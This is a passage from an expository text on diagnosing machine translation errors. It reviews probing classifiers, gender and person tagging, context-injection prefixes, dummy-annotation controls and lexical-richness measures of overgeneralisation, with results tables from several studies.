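|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verbs | 90.95 | 64.55 | 87.05 | 76.70 |
| Verbs that take each tense 20–80% of the time | 86.10 | 64.60 | 73.95 | 52.40 |
| 30–70% | 86.20 | 74.55 | 65.10 | 60.65 |
| 40–60% | 77.10 | 72.60 | 66.10 | 60.70 |

Vanmassenhove then had the networks translate the same test sets and compared the tenses in their output with those in the human translations. The tenses matched less often than the classifier's results had suggested they would. Vanmassenhove concluded that the encoder captured aspectual information, but that part of it was lost during decoding.

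If so, the conclusion that the model lacks the knowledge would be false for some of the wrong tenses, because the vector would have contained enough information to choose the right one. A reader of the translations sees the same wrong verb whether the encoder failed to capture the clue or the decoder failed to use it.

But the 91% for French overstates how much information about context the vectors contain. A classifier that recognised only the verb would do well on the full test set, because a verb like *jumped* is enough to predict the tense. On the most evenly balanced verbs, where context matters most, the classifier beat the baseline by only 4.5 points in French and 5.4 in Spanish. With 2,000 sentences, these gaps are unlikely to be chance, so the vectors contain some useful context, but not much. Choosing each verb's usual tense would have been a better baseline.

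Comparing the classifier with the translations also slightly favours the classifier, which had 40,000 labelled examples of a choice between two options, while the decoder had to produce a whole sentence. The human translator of "He ran" could have used either tense, so some of the "errors" of both may be good French.

### Evidence from inside and outside

Experiments like this one are common in research on what neural networks learn. Belinkov and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the vectors for single words and found differences between layers that no one could have identified from the translations alone. The lower layers of their models represented word forms and parts of speech best, while the higher layers were better for word meaning and for relations between distant words.

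They also point out that a challenge set can test the quality of the whole model but doesn't directly assess what the model has learned to represent. That is true, but classifiers show only that information is present in the vectors, not that the model uses it to translate.

Even finding the information in the vectors sometimes means little. In the 2016 study that inspired Vanmassenhove's experiment, a classifier could tell active sentences from passive ones with about 93% accuracy. But English passives contain a form of *be*, so the vectors may just have preserved the words. Vanmassenhove chose aspect because the English simple past has no such marker for it.

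The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If the translations are wrong but a classifier can recover the information, the decoder is the component to investigate. If the classifier also fails, the model is more likely to lack the information, although a more powerful classifier might still recover it.

### Asking the model in another way

Language models can both translate and answer questions, so a tester can sometimes find knowledge that a model has but doesn't use when translating, without inspecting its internals. For each culture-specific item, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a four-option multiple-choice question about the best translation. They put the questions to seven open models and compared each model's answers with its translations.

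In one case, a Chinese sentence describes women with the word *xinyan*, and the human translator wrote that they are "stubborn". The model picked "stubbornness" in the quiz but wrote "Women are all heart-eyed" in its own translation.

Across the benchmark, correct answers went with better translations. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy on sentences where it had answered every question correctly and 4.52 on the others. But a noticeable share of the translations were poor even when all the answers were right. Yuan and colleagues also had models list the culture-specific items in a sentence, explain them and suggest translations, then translate with these notes in the prompt. They report better scores for several models. Since the models wrote the notes themselves, they must already have had at least some of the knowledge.

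The quiz is an easy test of knowledge. Guessing gets one question in four right on average, and GPT-4o had instructions to make the wrong options clearly wrong, so a model could often find the answer by elimination. Recognising "stubbornness" in a list is also easier than thinking of it. A stricter test would require the model to give the meaning without any options.

Still, this method can overturn a diagnosis that rests on translations alone. A good answer is evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a bad answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing, because another question might have worked. The method doesn't work on dedicated translation models, which will only translate the question.

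### Good translations without the rule

Inferring from good translations that a system knows a rule is no safer than inferring from errors that it lacks one. The neural system that always wrote *vous* had correct verb agreement for 94% of the pronouns translated from *you*. Because it never wrote *tu*, this result doesn't show whether it could conjugate a verb after that pronoun.

*M-GATE* provides broader evidence from 53 language models. Besides translating, the models had to classify single sentences by whether they contained any grammar or spelling mistakes. Professional linguists wrote 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them with an error. One Finnish sentence about going to Thailand, for instance, uses *Thaimaaseen* instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*. A Czech sentence about avoiding mistakes puts the word for "mistakes" in the dative, but the verb *vyvarovat se* requires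 the genitive.

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient. With TP for errors correctly reported, TN for correct sentences accepted, FP for false alarms and FN for missed errors,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The best model scored 0.36, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers if it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Many models that translated competently scored close to 0, and they mostly erred by accepting faulty sentences. Letting models reason before answering reliably improved their translations but made some of them worse at spotting errors.

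The sentences were unusually hard by design. A linguist could submit one only if at least two of five language models misjudged it, and the final selection favoured those that fooled the most models. "Close to chance" therefore describes performance on sentences chosen to fool models, not on ordinary Finnish. The choice of the five models doesn't seem to have affected the leading models' scores much. Leaving out the sentences that depended on a model from the same company changed the scores of Google's and OpenAI's models by 0.02 or less.

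The way *M-GATE* scores translation matters more here, because a model can get a high score despite faulty Finnish endings. The model translates an English sentence into Finnish and back, and judges compare the two English versions. If it wrongly writes *Thaimaaseen* in the Finnish, the English translated back from it will still read "to Thailand", so the mistake doesn't lower the score.

That doesn't prove that the models make these mistakes. A model might always write *Thaimaahan* yet accept *Thaimaaseen* in others' text, as people often overlook errors they would never make. To find out, one would have to give it English sentences about travelling to Thailand and read its Finnish translations.

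## Supplying the missing information to test a diagnosis

Suppose a system translates "I am happy" as "Je suis heureux" when the speaker is a woman. A tester who suspects that the system lacks only the speaker's gender can supply the gender and translate the sentence again. If the output changes to "Je suis heureuse", the system could already produce the feminine form. If the output stays masculine, the system has another problem too.

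The same reasoning applies to any diagnosis that a system fails because it lacks some information. If the diagnosis is right, supplying that information should remove the error and leave the rest of the translation unchanged. That result is stronger evidence than a longer list of errors, because the tester changes one thing and observes the effect.

### What the test needs

The tester should count the suspected error itself, such as masculine adjectives that describe a woman, because an overall quality score can change for many other reasons.

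Adding material to the input may also change a translation regardless of what the material contains. Comparing an informative tag such as FEMALE with an uninformative one of the same form, such as PERSON, helps isolate the effect of the content. A wrong tag is also useful, because if MALE brings back "heureux", the system must be using the tag's content.

Some translations should not change when a gender tag is added. "I sleep" is "Je dors" whatever the speaker's gender, so a tag that changes this translation has an effect beyond supplying missing information.

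It also matters whether the tester gives the information to an existing system or trains a new one. Two separately trained models always differ a little by chance, and a tester with only output access can't train anything. Most early experiments trained new models anyway, because a dedicated translation model can't interpret a tag that never occurred in its training data.

### Marking English verbs with person and number

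Phrase-based systems often got French verb endings wrong. Vanmassenhove suspected that this was because an English form like *work* can correspond to *travaille*, *travaillons*, *travaillez* and several others. The remedy was to mark the person on the English verb before translation:

1. Label each English word with its part of speech.
2. Find the pronouns *I*, *you* and *we*.
3. Attach the person and number to the nearest verb within the next four words, so that "we work" becomes "we work1pl". In questions, look at the two words before the pronoun first.
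4. Leave all other verbs unchanged.

Verbs after *he*, *she* and *it* need no mark because they already end in *-s* in the present tense. Once the other verbs have marks, *work* without a mark indicates the third person plural.

Vanmassenhove trained phrase-based systems on up to 600,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, with and without the marks, then checked the verbs in 60 test sentences by hand. The table gives the results for the largest training set. It also includes a neural system trained on the same sentences without marks, and Google's neural system as of April 2019. The last column is the plain average of the other five.

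| Correct agreement (%) | I | you | he, she, it | we | they | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 78.6 | 57.1 | 93.3 | 70.6 | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Phrase-based with marks | 92.9 | 82.8 | 93.1 | 83.3 | 81.8 | 86.8 |
| Neural, no marks | 95.2 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 100 | 95.6 |
| Google, no marks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The marks helped most where the diagnosis predicted they would. For "We help relatives as much as patients", the original system wrote "Nous aider", with an infinitive, and the system with marks correctly wrote "Nous aidons". Verbs after *he*, *she* and *it*, which had no marks, stayed at 93%. The percentage for *they* rose, but only from 10 verbs out of 13 to 9 out of 11, which is too few verbs to show a real change.

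The experiment had no uninformative marks for comparison. Still, it is hard to see how meaningless endings could have repaired the verbs after *I*, *you* and *we* and left the others as they were. Meaningless endings would more likely have done harm by splitting each verb into several rarer ones. (One mark even ended up in the French. Neither phrase-based system had seen the verb *drill* in training, so both copied it, and the one with marks wrote "nous drill1pl".)

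The marks added no new information, since the pronoun was already in the sentence, usually a word or two from the verb. The phrase-based system needed the information on the verb itself, while the neural system could use the pronoun. Without marks, the neural system made far fewer agreement errors than the phrase-based system did with them. Missing information about the verb's person was therefore a good diagnosis for the phrase-based system but a poor one for the neural system that succeeded it.

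The neural scores may be slightly too high. Vanmassenhove checked only whether the French verb agreed with the French subject, so "On nous dit" ("They tell us") counted as a correct translation of "Jakub told us". Google's perfect score also comes from only 60 sentences. After a long search, Vanmassenhove found an agreement error in its output, in a sentence with "you and I" as the subject of two verbs. Google's system got the first verb right but gave the second the subject *vous*, which leaves out the speaker.

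### A repair that BLEU did not register

Vanmassenhove also computed BLEU on a larger set of 1,098 sentences. The score was 21.6 without the marks and 21.5 with them, so anyone who looked only at BLEU would have concluded that the marks were useless.

For example, the reference for the test sentence "I know who you are" was "Je sais qui tu es", with the informal *tu*. The original system produced the ungrammatical "qui vous sont", and the system with marks produced the correct "qui vous êtes". Neither *sont* nor *êtes* occurs in the reference, so both translations got the same score.

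BLEU can therefore fail to reflect a repair that worked. It can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to the suspected error, as the experiments on gender show.

### Telling the system who is speaking

The speaker's gender is a clearer example of missing information than verb agreement, because the source sentence often doesn't indicate it. Vanmassenhove matched the European Parliament's records with information about its members and tagged the start of every English sentence with the speaker's gender, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". For each of ten target languages, Vanmassenhove trained one neural system on the tagged sentences and another on the same sentences without tags.

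French, Italian, Portuguese, Greek and Spanish have adjectives or verb forms that agree with the speaker's gender, so the tag should help there. It should make little difference in the other five languages, which lack this kind of agreement. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Target language | BLEU without tag | BLEU with tag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44* |
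| Italian | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29* |
| Portuguese | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
| Danish | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31* |
| Dutch | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |
| German | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Swedish | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
| Finnish | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47* |

The results support the diagnosis only slightly. French accounts for most of the difference between the two groups. Spanish did not improve, although the diagnosis predicted it would, and the diagnosis does not explain why Danish improved more than Italian.

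For French, Vanmassenhove also tested men's and women's sentences separately. About two thirds of the sentences in the English–French data come from men, and a system that leans towards masculine forms will already be right about most male speakers. The tag should therefore improve translations of women's sentences much more.

| English–French test sentences | BLEU without tag | BLEU with tag | Change |
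|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 37.58 | 38.71 | +1.13 |
| Women | 37.75 | 38.97 | +1.22 |
| Men, sentences with "I" | 39.00 | 39.66 | +0.66 |
| Women, sentences with "I" | 37.32 | 38.57 | +1.25 |

On sentences with "I", where agreement with the speaker is most likely, translations of women's speeches improved almost twice as much as those of men's. But on sentences in general, the two gains were nearly equal. Correcting feminine endings can't explain why translations of men's speeches improved by more than a point, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

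Vanmassenhove found part of the answer in word choice. For "I think that", the system without tags wrote "je crois que" and the one with tags wrote "je pense que", which matched the reference. In the French data, *crois* was the 303rd most frequent word for men and the 373rd for women, while *pense* had almost the same rank for both. The system had learned from the tags something about how men and women talk in the European Parliament, as well as the gender of adjectives. Vanmassenhove regards this as an arguably undesirable side effect, since few women would want a translation system to make them sound less assertive.

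Individual sentences are better evidence for the original diagnosis. For a woman who said "I am happy that", the tag changed *heureux* to *heureuse*. For a man who mentioned being vice-president, it changed the feminine *vice-présidente* to the masculine *vice-président*. But for a woman who said "I am embarrassed that", the systems with and without the tag both used the masculine. The tagged system received the speaker's gender but did not use it, so missing information was not the only problem. Without a count of such endings, we can't tell how often the tag corrected the gender and how often it failed to.

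### Hints for a closed system

In *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation with Black-box Context Injection*, Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019) ran this test without any training by adding a few ordinary English words before the source sentence. If the input is "She said to them: I am nice", a system that can work out whom *I* refers to has the speaker's gender and the fact that she is addressing several people. The tester then deletes the translated prefix, which was easy because 99.8% of the translations kept it separate.

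Their main test used Google Translate from English into Hebrew, where "I am nice" is *ani nehmad* for a man and *ani nehmada* for a woman. The text was a 1,244-sentence stand-up routine by Sarah Silverman, so the correct prefix was "She said to them". They also tried prefixes that were wrong or gave no gender.

| Prefix | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 18.67 |
| He said: | 19.20 |
| He said to them: | 19.50 |
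| I said: | 19.84 |
| I said to them: | 20.23 |
| She said: | 20.80 |
| She said to them: | 20.97 |

The correct hint raised BLEU by 2.3 points, but only 0.74 of those can be credited to the word *she*. "I said to them", which gives no gender, accounts for the other 1.56. Even "He said", which gives the wrong gender, raised the score. Moryossef and colleagues suggest that the word *said* nudged the system towards spoken language, which suits a comedy routine. Without these comparisons, the full gain would have looked like convincing evidence that the system had lacked the speaker's gender.

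They then measured the endings directly, using a Hebrew parser to find the verbs and adjectives that went with "I" and counting how many were feminine. Without a prefix, the model's output had far fewer feminine forms than the human translation. Adding "He said" reduced the number further, while "I said" kept it at about the level without a prefix. "She said" brought it much closer to the human translation, though still somewhat below. Adding "to them" had a similar effect on the plural forms of *you*.

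This result is about as clear as such a test can give, since the right hint reduced the error, the wrong one increased it, and the neutral one had no effect, all in the same unmodified system. Google Translate could already produce feminine Hebrew forms, and in most of these sentences it had lacked only the information that called for them.

The method works better in some languages than in others. Moryossef and colleagues tried one sentence in each of ten languages, once after "He said" and once after "She said", and the system produced the right form both times in six of them. In Russian, the translation of "I wrote a message" stayed masculine after "She said". One sentence is too few to judge a language by, but the Russian example shows why a failed hint is hard to interpret. The system may be unable to produce the feminine form, or it may not have connected *she* with *I*.

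### Adding grammar and meaning to every word

Sennrich and Haddow (2016), in *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation*, supplied much broader information. They began with errors that seemed to result from missing grammar. Their neural system translated *close* in "We thought a win like this might be close" as *schließen*, the German verb for closing a door. Labeling *close* as an adjective ought to prevent this error.

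They had automatic tools label every source word, and gave each kind of label its own vector. The network's input for a token was then

input = [word vector ; part-of-speech vector ; dependency vector ; …]

where the semicolons mean that the vectors are joined end to end. The total length stayed at 500 numbers, so a larger input vector could not explain any improvement. The table shows BLEU on the 2016 news test. A lemma is a word's dictionary form, and a dependency label gives its grammatical role, such as subject.

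| Labels added | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 27.8 |
| Lemmas | 32.3 | 28.5 |
| Part of speech | 32.4 | 28.9 |
| Dependency labels | 31.8 | 28.0 |
| Case, gender, tense and so on | 32.4 | not tested |
| Position of the subword in its word | 31.5 | 28.1 |
| All available | 32.9 | 28.4 |

Most labels helped on their own, but combining them gained less than the sum of their separate gains. For German–English, the separate gains total 3.4 points, while all the labels together gained 1.5. For English–German, part of speech alone did better than all the labels combined. Sennrich and Haddow point out that the labels overlap. For example, a German noun's case and its dependency label can both show whether it is the subject or the object, so a system gains little from having both.

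More training data also reduced the benefit in one direction. When Sennrich and Haddow added millions of machine-translated sentence pairs, the labels still improved German–English by a point, but English–German only rose from 33.1 to 33.2. Perhaps the stronger system had learned from plain text the information that the labels had previously supplied. Sennrich and Haddow also mention that their labelling tools may have made more mistakes on the machine-translated text. They expected the benefit of such labels to shrink as neural networks improved.

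With all the labels, the system translated *close* correctly. This fits the diagnosis, but it is only one sentence, and the experiment didn't measure how many other confusions between adjectives and verbs disappeared. BLEU shows that the labels improved translation overall, but not whether they reduced these confusions.

### When the source of a gain is unclear

Vanmassenhove extended the method to meaning. A program assigned English nouns and verbs to 41 broad classes called supersenses, such as ANIMAL, FOOD or *motion*. Another added supertags, detailed grammatical labels that show how a word combines with its neighbours. The idea was that some constructions require both kinds of knowledge, such as the German sentence "Anna fehlt ihrem Kater", which means that Anna's cat misses her. In 2019 Google translated it as "Anna is missing her hangover", reversing the roles and choosing the wrong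 meaning of *Kater*.

Vanmassenhove trained systems on a million sentence pairs and measured BLEU every 10,000 training steps. The table gives each system's best score. The English–French test consisted of news, and the English–German test came from the European Parliament, like the training data.

| Labels added | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.45 | 22.32 |
| Position of the subword in its word | 22.87 | 22.27 |
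| Part of speech | 22.99 | 22.66 |
| Supertags | 22.53 | 22.47 |
| Supersenses | 22.83 | 22.77 |
| Supertags and supersenses | 23.00 | 22.85 |

The combination of supertags and supersenses scored highest in both languages, and Vanmassenhove took this as support for the idea that the two are especially useful together. The French results support this only weakly. Part-of-speech labels alone did almost as well as the combination, and labels that only show whether a token begins, continues or ends a word were just slightly behind, even though they contain almost no grammar or meaning. In German, the position labels gave no benefit, so the linguistic content looks more likely to have mattered there. All the differences are about half a point or less, and chance may have affected the ranking because each system's score is the best of 15.

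Vanmassenhove read the translations to find out what had improved them, but found it very hard to tell with several kinds of labels in use at once, and so moved on to a single phenomenon, the speaker's gender. The cat and hangover error doesn't help identify the source of the improvements either, because it occurred in translation into English, and the experiments all translated out of English.

Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019) show in *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed* how misleading a gain can be without an uninformative control. They trained Transformers to translate and analyse grammar at the same time. An attention head computes how strongly each word should draw on each of the others, and they trained one head to point from each word to the word it depends on grammatically, as an article depends on its noun. BLEU rose from 36.66 to 38.01 for Czech–English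 and from 13.96 to 14.27 for German–Czech, and both gains were statistically significant.

Pham and colleagues got identical gains when they repeated the experiment with fake grammar in which every word depended on the word before it, so the gains don't show that the systems had lacked syntax. They suspect that training the head to follow any simple pattern steadied the network. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) uses this case to argue that researchers should always compare linguistic annotation with dummy annotation in the same style.

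A dummy task can also reveal a benefit that would otherwise stay hidden. In another experiment, Pham and colleagues alternated translation with a second task, and each one they tried made the German–Czech translations worse. BLEU fell from 19.74 to 17.87 when the second task was predicting grammatical labels, to 17.51 when it was counting the words of the sentence, and to 16.07 when it was copying the sentence. Even with no second task, adding a token at the end of every sentence to mark the task as translation lowered the score to 18.20. They concluded that the grammar was useful, but that its benefit was smaller than the harm from learning a second task. The margin over counting is small, and the tasks probably weren't equally difficult, so the result only hints that the grammar helped.

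### Showing language models the verification rules

Language models make the test much easier, because the tester can add the extra information to the prompt without changing the model. A large recent example uses the Last Translation Benchmark, which contains deliberately hard texts and hand-written verification rules. Zouhar and colleagues had language models translate the texts under three conditions: with only the text, after writing their own rules for a good translation, and with the human-written rules. The table shows averages across models, with the score from a general language-model judge for comparison.

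| What the model received | Passes all rules (%) | General judge (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 7.3 | 68.6 |
| Text and rules the model wrote itself | 13.0 | 69.6 |
| Text and human-written rules | 89.8 | 85.9 |

This design has some of the controls that the older experiments lacked. The pass rate measures the targeted error directly. The self-written rules serve as a rough dummy, since they also make the prompt longer and draw attention to possible mistakes, but contain nothing the model couldn't produce itself. They account for fewer than 6 of the 82 points gained with human rules. Zouhar and colleagues attribute even this small improvement to the extra reasoning. The judge's scores suggest that following the rules didn't make the rest of the translation worse.

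Other automatic metrics would have given a different impression. With human rules, the score from a reference-free version of MetricX fell from 81.7 to 79.7, even though the models avoided most of the errors. An older metric based on character overlap rose from 50 to 64, perhaps partly because the rules often contain words from the reference.

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the models can usually meet the requirements but can't identify what makes a text difficult. The self-written rules support this, since the models failed to predict most of their own mistakes even though the prompt called for specific, checkable rules and gave three good examples. To write a rule against translating "nurse" as *sestra*, a model has to recognise that the nurses are men, in which case it hardly needs the rule.

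Many of the human rules, however, state the answer. In one, *mon pain* "translates to 'my crush' or equivalent". Another explains that a Catalan expression about an unopened melon refers to someone whose abilities are still unknown. A model that has never seen these expressions can follow such rules as easily as one that knows the expressions but failed to use that knowledge. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of *babka*. If the rule specifies that the word means a pastry here, one would expect the model to translate it correctly.

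Some rules reveal much less of the answer. For example, a rule that the translation must be a creative pun still leaves the model to find one. The 89.8% average combines both types of rule, and separate results for each would be far more informative. If pass rates also rose steeply for rules that only describe the problem, the models' main weakness would indeed be that they don't notice it.

The rules also gave the models more text to process before they translated, as did the notes on culture-specific items that Yuan and colleagues had models write for themselves. A fair control would be an equally long note about something irrelevant.

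### Absent, unnoticed or unknown

A successful hint can mean three different things, and each calls for a different remedy.

If the information was absent from the input, as Silverman's gender was, someone has to supply it from the surrounding text or a record of who is speaking.

The missing information may have been present in the sentence but unused, like the men's record in the sentence about the nurses. Similarly, the phrase-based systems could not reliably use the pronoun next to an English verb until it was attached to the verb. In these cases, the remedy is to make better use of the sentence.

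The model may instead lack information about the language, such as the slang meaning of *mon pain*. The clue then doesn't help, however well the model processes it. The model needs a dictionary entry or more training data.

To tell the last two apart, a tester can give hints of increasing strength and see which one first corrects the translation:

| Hint | The two nurses, into Czech | *Mon pain*, into English |
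|---|---|---|
| Where to look | Check whether the nurses are men or women. | Check what *mon pain* means here. |
| The fact | The nurses are men. | It is slang for someone's crush. |
| The wording | Use *zdravotníci*. | Write "my crush". |

If the weakest hint is enough, the model had the information it needed but didn't use it. If the model translates *mon pain* correctly only after the definition, it probably hadn't learned the expression. If it needs the second hint for the nurses, it more likely failed to infer from "men's record" that they are men. If the input states that the nurses are men and the model still writes *sestry*, the problem is finding the Czech word, not understanding the English.

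A tester who starts with a definition, the strongest hint, learns almost nothing from success, because a definition corrects the translation whether or not the model already knew the word. Trying weaker hints first is more informative, though failure after a weak hint is not conclusive, since another wording might have worked.

The hints also need testing on sentences where the ordinary translation is right. In "J'ai acheté mon pain à la boulangerie", *mon pain* means "my bread". If a request to check the phrase makes the model translate it as "my crush" here too, the hint has biased the model toward unusual meanings, and its success on the slang sentence is little evidence that the model had learned the slang.

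## Overgeneralisation as a common cause

A hint tests one diagnosis of one kind of error. Vanmassenhove also asked whether errors of number, gender and aspect might share a cause. The hypothesis is that systems that learn from data overgeneralise, so frequent forms become more frequent in their output and rare forms become rarer or disappear.

The argument starts from English words with several French translations. *Uncountable* can be translated by the near-synonyms *innombrable*, *incalculable* or *indénombrable*, while *see* can be *vois*, *voyons* or *voyez*, depending on the subject. A person can easily tell these cases apart, but in both a statistical system chooses between target words with different probabilities. If it favours the most common word, it loses some variety with *uncountable* but makes a grammatical error with *see*. The same tendency would then explain both the lost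 synonyms and the use of masculine adjectives for women.

### Measuring lexical richness

Lexical richness is the variety of words in a text. Here are two toy texts of seven words each:

- A: the big dog saw the large cat
- B: the big dog saw the big cat

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

Text A has six different words and scores 6/7, or 0.86. Text B has five and scores 0.71. The ratio falls as a text gets longer and words repeat, so it is only suitable for comparing texts of similar length.

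Yule's I is less sensitive to length. With V for the number of different words and f for how often each one occurs,

I = V² / (Σf² − V)

In text A, *the* occurs twice and five words occur once, so Σf² is 4 + 5 = 9 and I is 36/3 = 12. In text B, Σf² is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 and I is 25/6, or about 4.2.

The third measure, MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity), tracks the type-token ratio word by word. When the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, the current stretch of text ends and the count starts again. MTLD is the average length of these stretches in words. In text B, the second *big* lowers the ratio to 4/6, which ends the first stretch after six words. Text A stays above the threshold throughout.

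### Twelve systems and their training data

Vanmassenhove trained phrase-based, recurrent and Transformer systems to translate from English into French and Spanish, using about 1.47 million sentence pairs per language from the European Parliament. Each type of system had one version trained on the original data and another trained on back-translated data, in which machine-translated English replaced the original.

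All twelve systems then translated the English side of the original training data. This is the easiest test, because the systems have already seen every sentence with its translation. The table gives the French results for the systems with original data.

| | Type-token ratio × 1,000 | Yule's I (scaled) | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original French | 2.93 | 9.28 | 127.2 |
| Phrase-based | 2.64 | 6.75 | 118.1 |
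| Recurrent | 0.87 | 0.71 | 109.5 |
| Transformer | 1.09 | 1.18 | 120.5 |

The original text had the highest score on every measure, in both languages, and also on unseen sentences.

To find out which words had disappeared from the output, Vanmassenhove compared each French word's relative frequency there with its relative frequency in the original. A word counted as frequent if it occurred more often than average in the original, and as rare otherwise.

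| Number of French words | Phrase-based | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, became more frequent | 3,362 | 3,710 | 3,839 |
| Frequent, became less frequent | 3,381 | 3,023 | 2,901 |
| Frequent, disappeared | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Rare, became more frequent | 32,577 | 10,157 | 12,398 |
| Rare, became less frequent | 46,714 | 18,683 | 24,403 |
| Rare, disappeared | 45,068 | 95,519 | 87,558 |

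The Transformer never used two thirds of the words in the original French.

These counts probably exaggerate the loss. Vanmassenhove used whole words instead of subwords, which kept the counting simple but meant the neural systems output a placeholder for any word they couldn't produce. The phrase-based systems copied unknown English words into the French, which made their vocabulary look larger.

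The counts also lack a second human translation for comparison. If a word occurs only once in some 40 million, another translator might easily have chosen a different one, and the table doesn't count new words that appear instead. Some rare words would "disappear" between two human translations too. The richness scores don't have this problem, because they treat both texts alike.

### The Spanish for "also"

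Vanmassenhove also examined the translations of 15 randomly chosen English words. The table shows how often each version of the Spanish text used each of three translations of *also*.

| Share (%) | *también* | *además* | *igualmente* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Spanish | 90.6 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Phrase-based | 96.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Recurrent | 97.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Transformer | 97.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Transformer, back-translated data | 98.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

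In the Transformer's output, the two less common words together fell from 9.3% to 2.4%, and *igualmente* fell from about one case in 50 to one in 1,000. For *picture*, all the systems similarly used *imagen* more than the original did, and the least common translations disappeared.

Back-translated data increased the share of *también* a little further for every type of system. But it didn't reduce variety in general, since the recurrent systems scored higher on all three richness measures with it.

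*También*, *además* and *igualmente* can all translate *also*, so few of these substitutions are likely to be errors. Supporting the hypothesis also requires evidence of a similar loss in word endings, where the wrong choice matters more.

### Fewer endings as well as fewer words

Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, tested for this loss in systems that used subwords. They also masked the words the phrase-based systems had copied. The Transformer's type-token ratio in French was 31% below the original, compared with 63% in the thesis, so the whole-word design had probably caused about half of the earlier loss. The phrase-based systems now scored below the Transformers on all three measures in French and Spanish.

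For word endings, they grouped the forms of each word and calculated the Shannon entropy of each group. If p is the share of each form,

H = −Σ p × ln p

H is zero when a word always has the same form and rises as its forms become more evenly distributed. They multiplied it by 100. These are the counts for the French word for "president":

| | *président* | *présidents* | *présidente* | *présidentes* | H |
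|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 | 18.1 |
| Phrase-based | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 | 12.8 |
| Recurrent | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 | 13.9 |

The feminine singular lost well over half its occurrences in every system. The masculine plural hardly changed, although it was almost as rare in the original. This is probably because English distinguishes *president* from *presidents* but usually doesn't mark the president's gender. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make a form disappear, and the risk seems greatest when little in the source also indicates which form to use.

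The average entropy of French words with at least two forms fell from 75.2 in the original to 73.1 with the Transformer, 69.3 with the recurrent system and 69.0 with the phrase-based system. So the Transformer lost much less variety in its endings than in its vocabulary.

### How well one cause fits the errors

Gender fits the overgeneralisation hypothesis best, as the *présidente* example shows. But Vanmassenhove observed that systems seemed to switch between masculine and feminine at random when the source was ambiguous. One system used the feminine *vice-présidente* for a man, which a simple preference for the more common form would not explain.

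Overgeneralisation is a poor explanation for errors in number agreement. The phrase-based and recurrent systems had almost the same average entropy in French, but the phrase-based system made far more errors than the neural one in Vanmassenhove's agreement experiment. The phrase-based system's short context explains that difference much better.

Overgeneralisation is a plausible cause of aspect errors, but the hypothesis needs another test. If a system overgeneralises, its errors should mostly replace a verb's less common tense with its more common one, and rarely the reverse. One could count both kinds of error from the translations alone.

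### Choosing the most probable word

A system can lose variety without having learned anything wrong. Suppose a model has learned that *también* is right 90.6% of the time, *además* 7.2% and *igualmente* 2.1%, and the context doesn't favour any of them. If the system samples words with these probabilities, its output will have the same mix as the training data. If it always picks the most probable word, it will write *también* every time. The Transformer's 97.6% is consistent with a model that learned the right proportions but used a search that favours the most likely translation.

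Vanmassenhove's account includes this search, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the search from that of learning. A tester with access to the model's scores could average the probability it gives *además* wherever *also* occurs. An average close to 7% would point to the search as the cause, and a much lower one would point to the learning.

There is some evidence that learning contributes. Vanmassenhove cites a 2018 study by Lu and colleagues in which gender bias grew as training progressed, though they did not study translation models.

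Language models usually choose each token by sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable ones more likely. *Optimising ChatGPT for creativity in literary translation* (Du, Guerberof Arenas et al., 2025) tested six combinations of temperature, prompt and text length. ChatGPT scored best at temperature 1.0 with a short request to translate "creatively", but human translators scored higher. Sampling alone is therefore unlikely to restore all the lost variety, although a creativity score measures more than variety of vocabulary.

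### Learning from translated text

Human translations also tend to use simpler and more conventional language than original writing, and the European Parliament data contain many of them. Vanmassenhove and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because they compare each system's output with the text it learned from. They are mostly right, since translated training text can't by itself explain why the output is poorer than that text. But a system translating from English might imitate the translated French in its data more than the original French. Comparing the output with each part separately would show whether it does.

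The problem is harder to rule out for language models, whose training data include large amounts of machine-translated web pages. *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation* (Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes a 2025 simulation in which Aranberri and Pascual trained a series of systems, each on the output of earlier ones. Most of the loss in vocabulary happened early, with a much slower decline afterwards, while word forms stayed fairly stable. Machine-translated training data can thus add to the loss.

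The effect may also depend on the source language. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) compares English texts machine-translated from many languages. Texts from Kinyarwanda had the least varied vocabulary, while those from Hungarian and Javanese had relatively rich vocabularies.

### Interference from English

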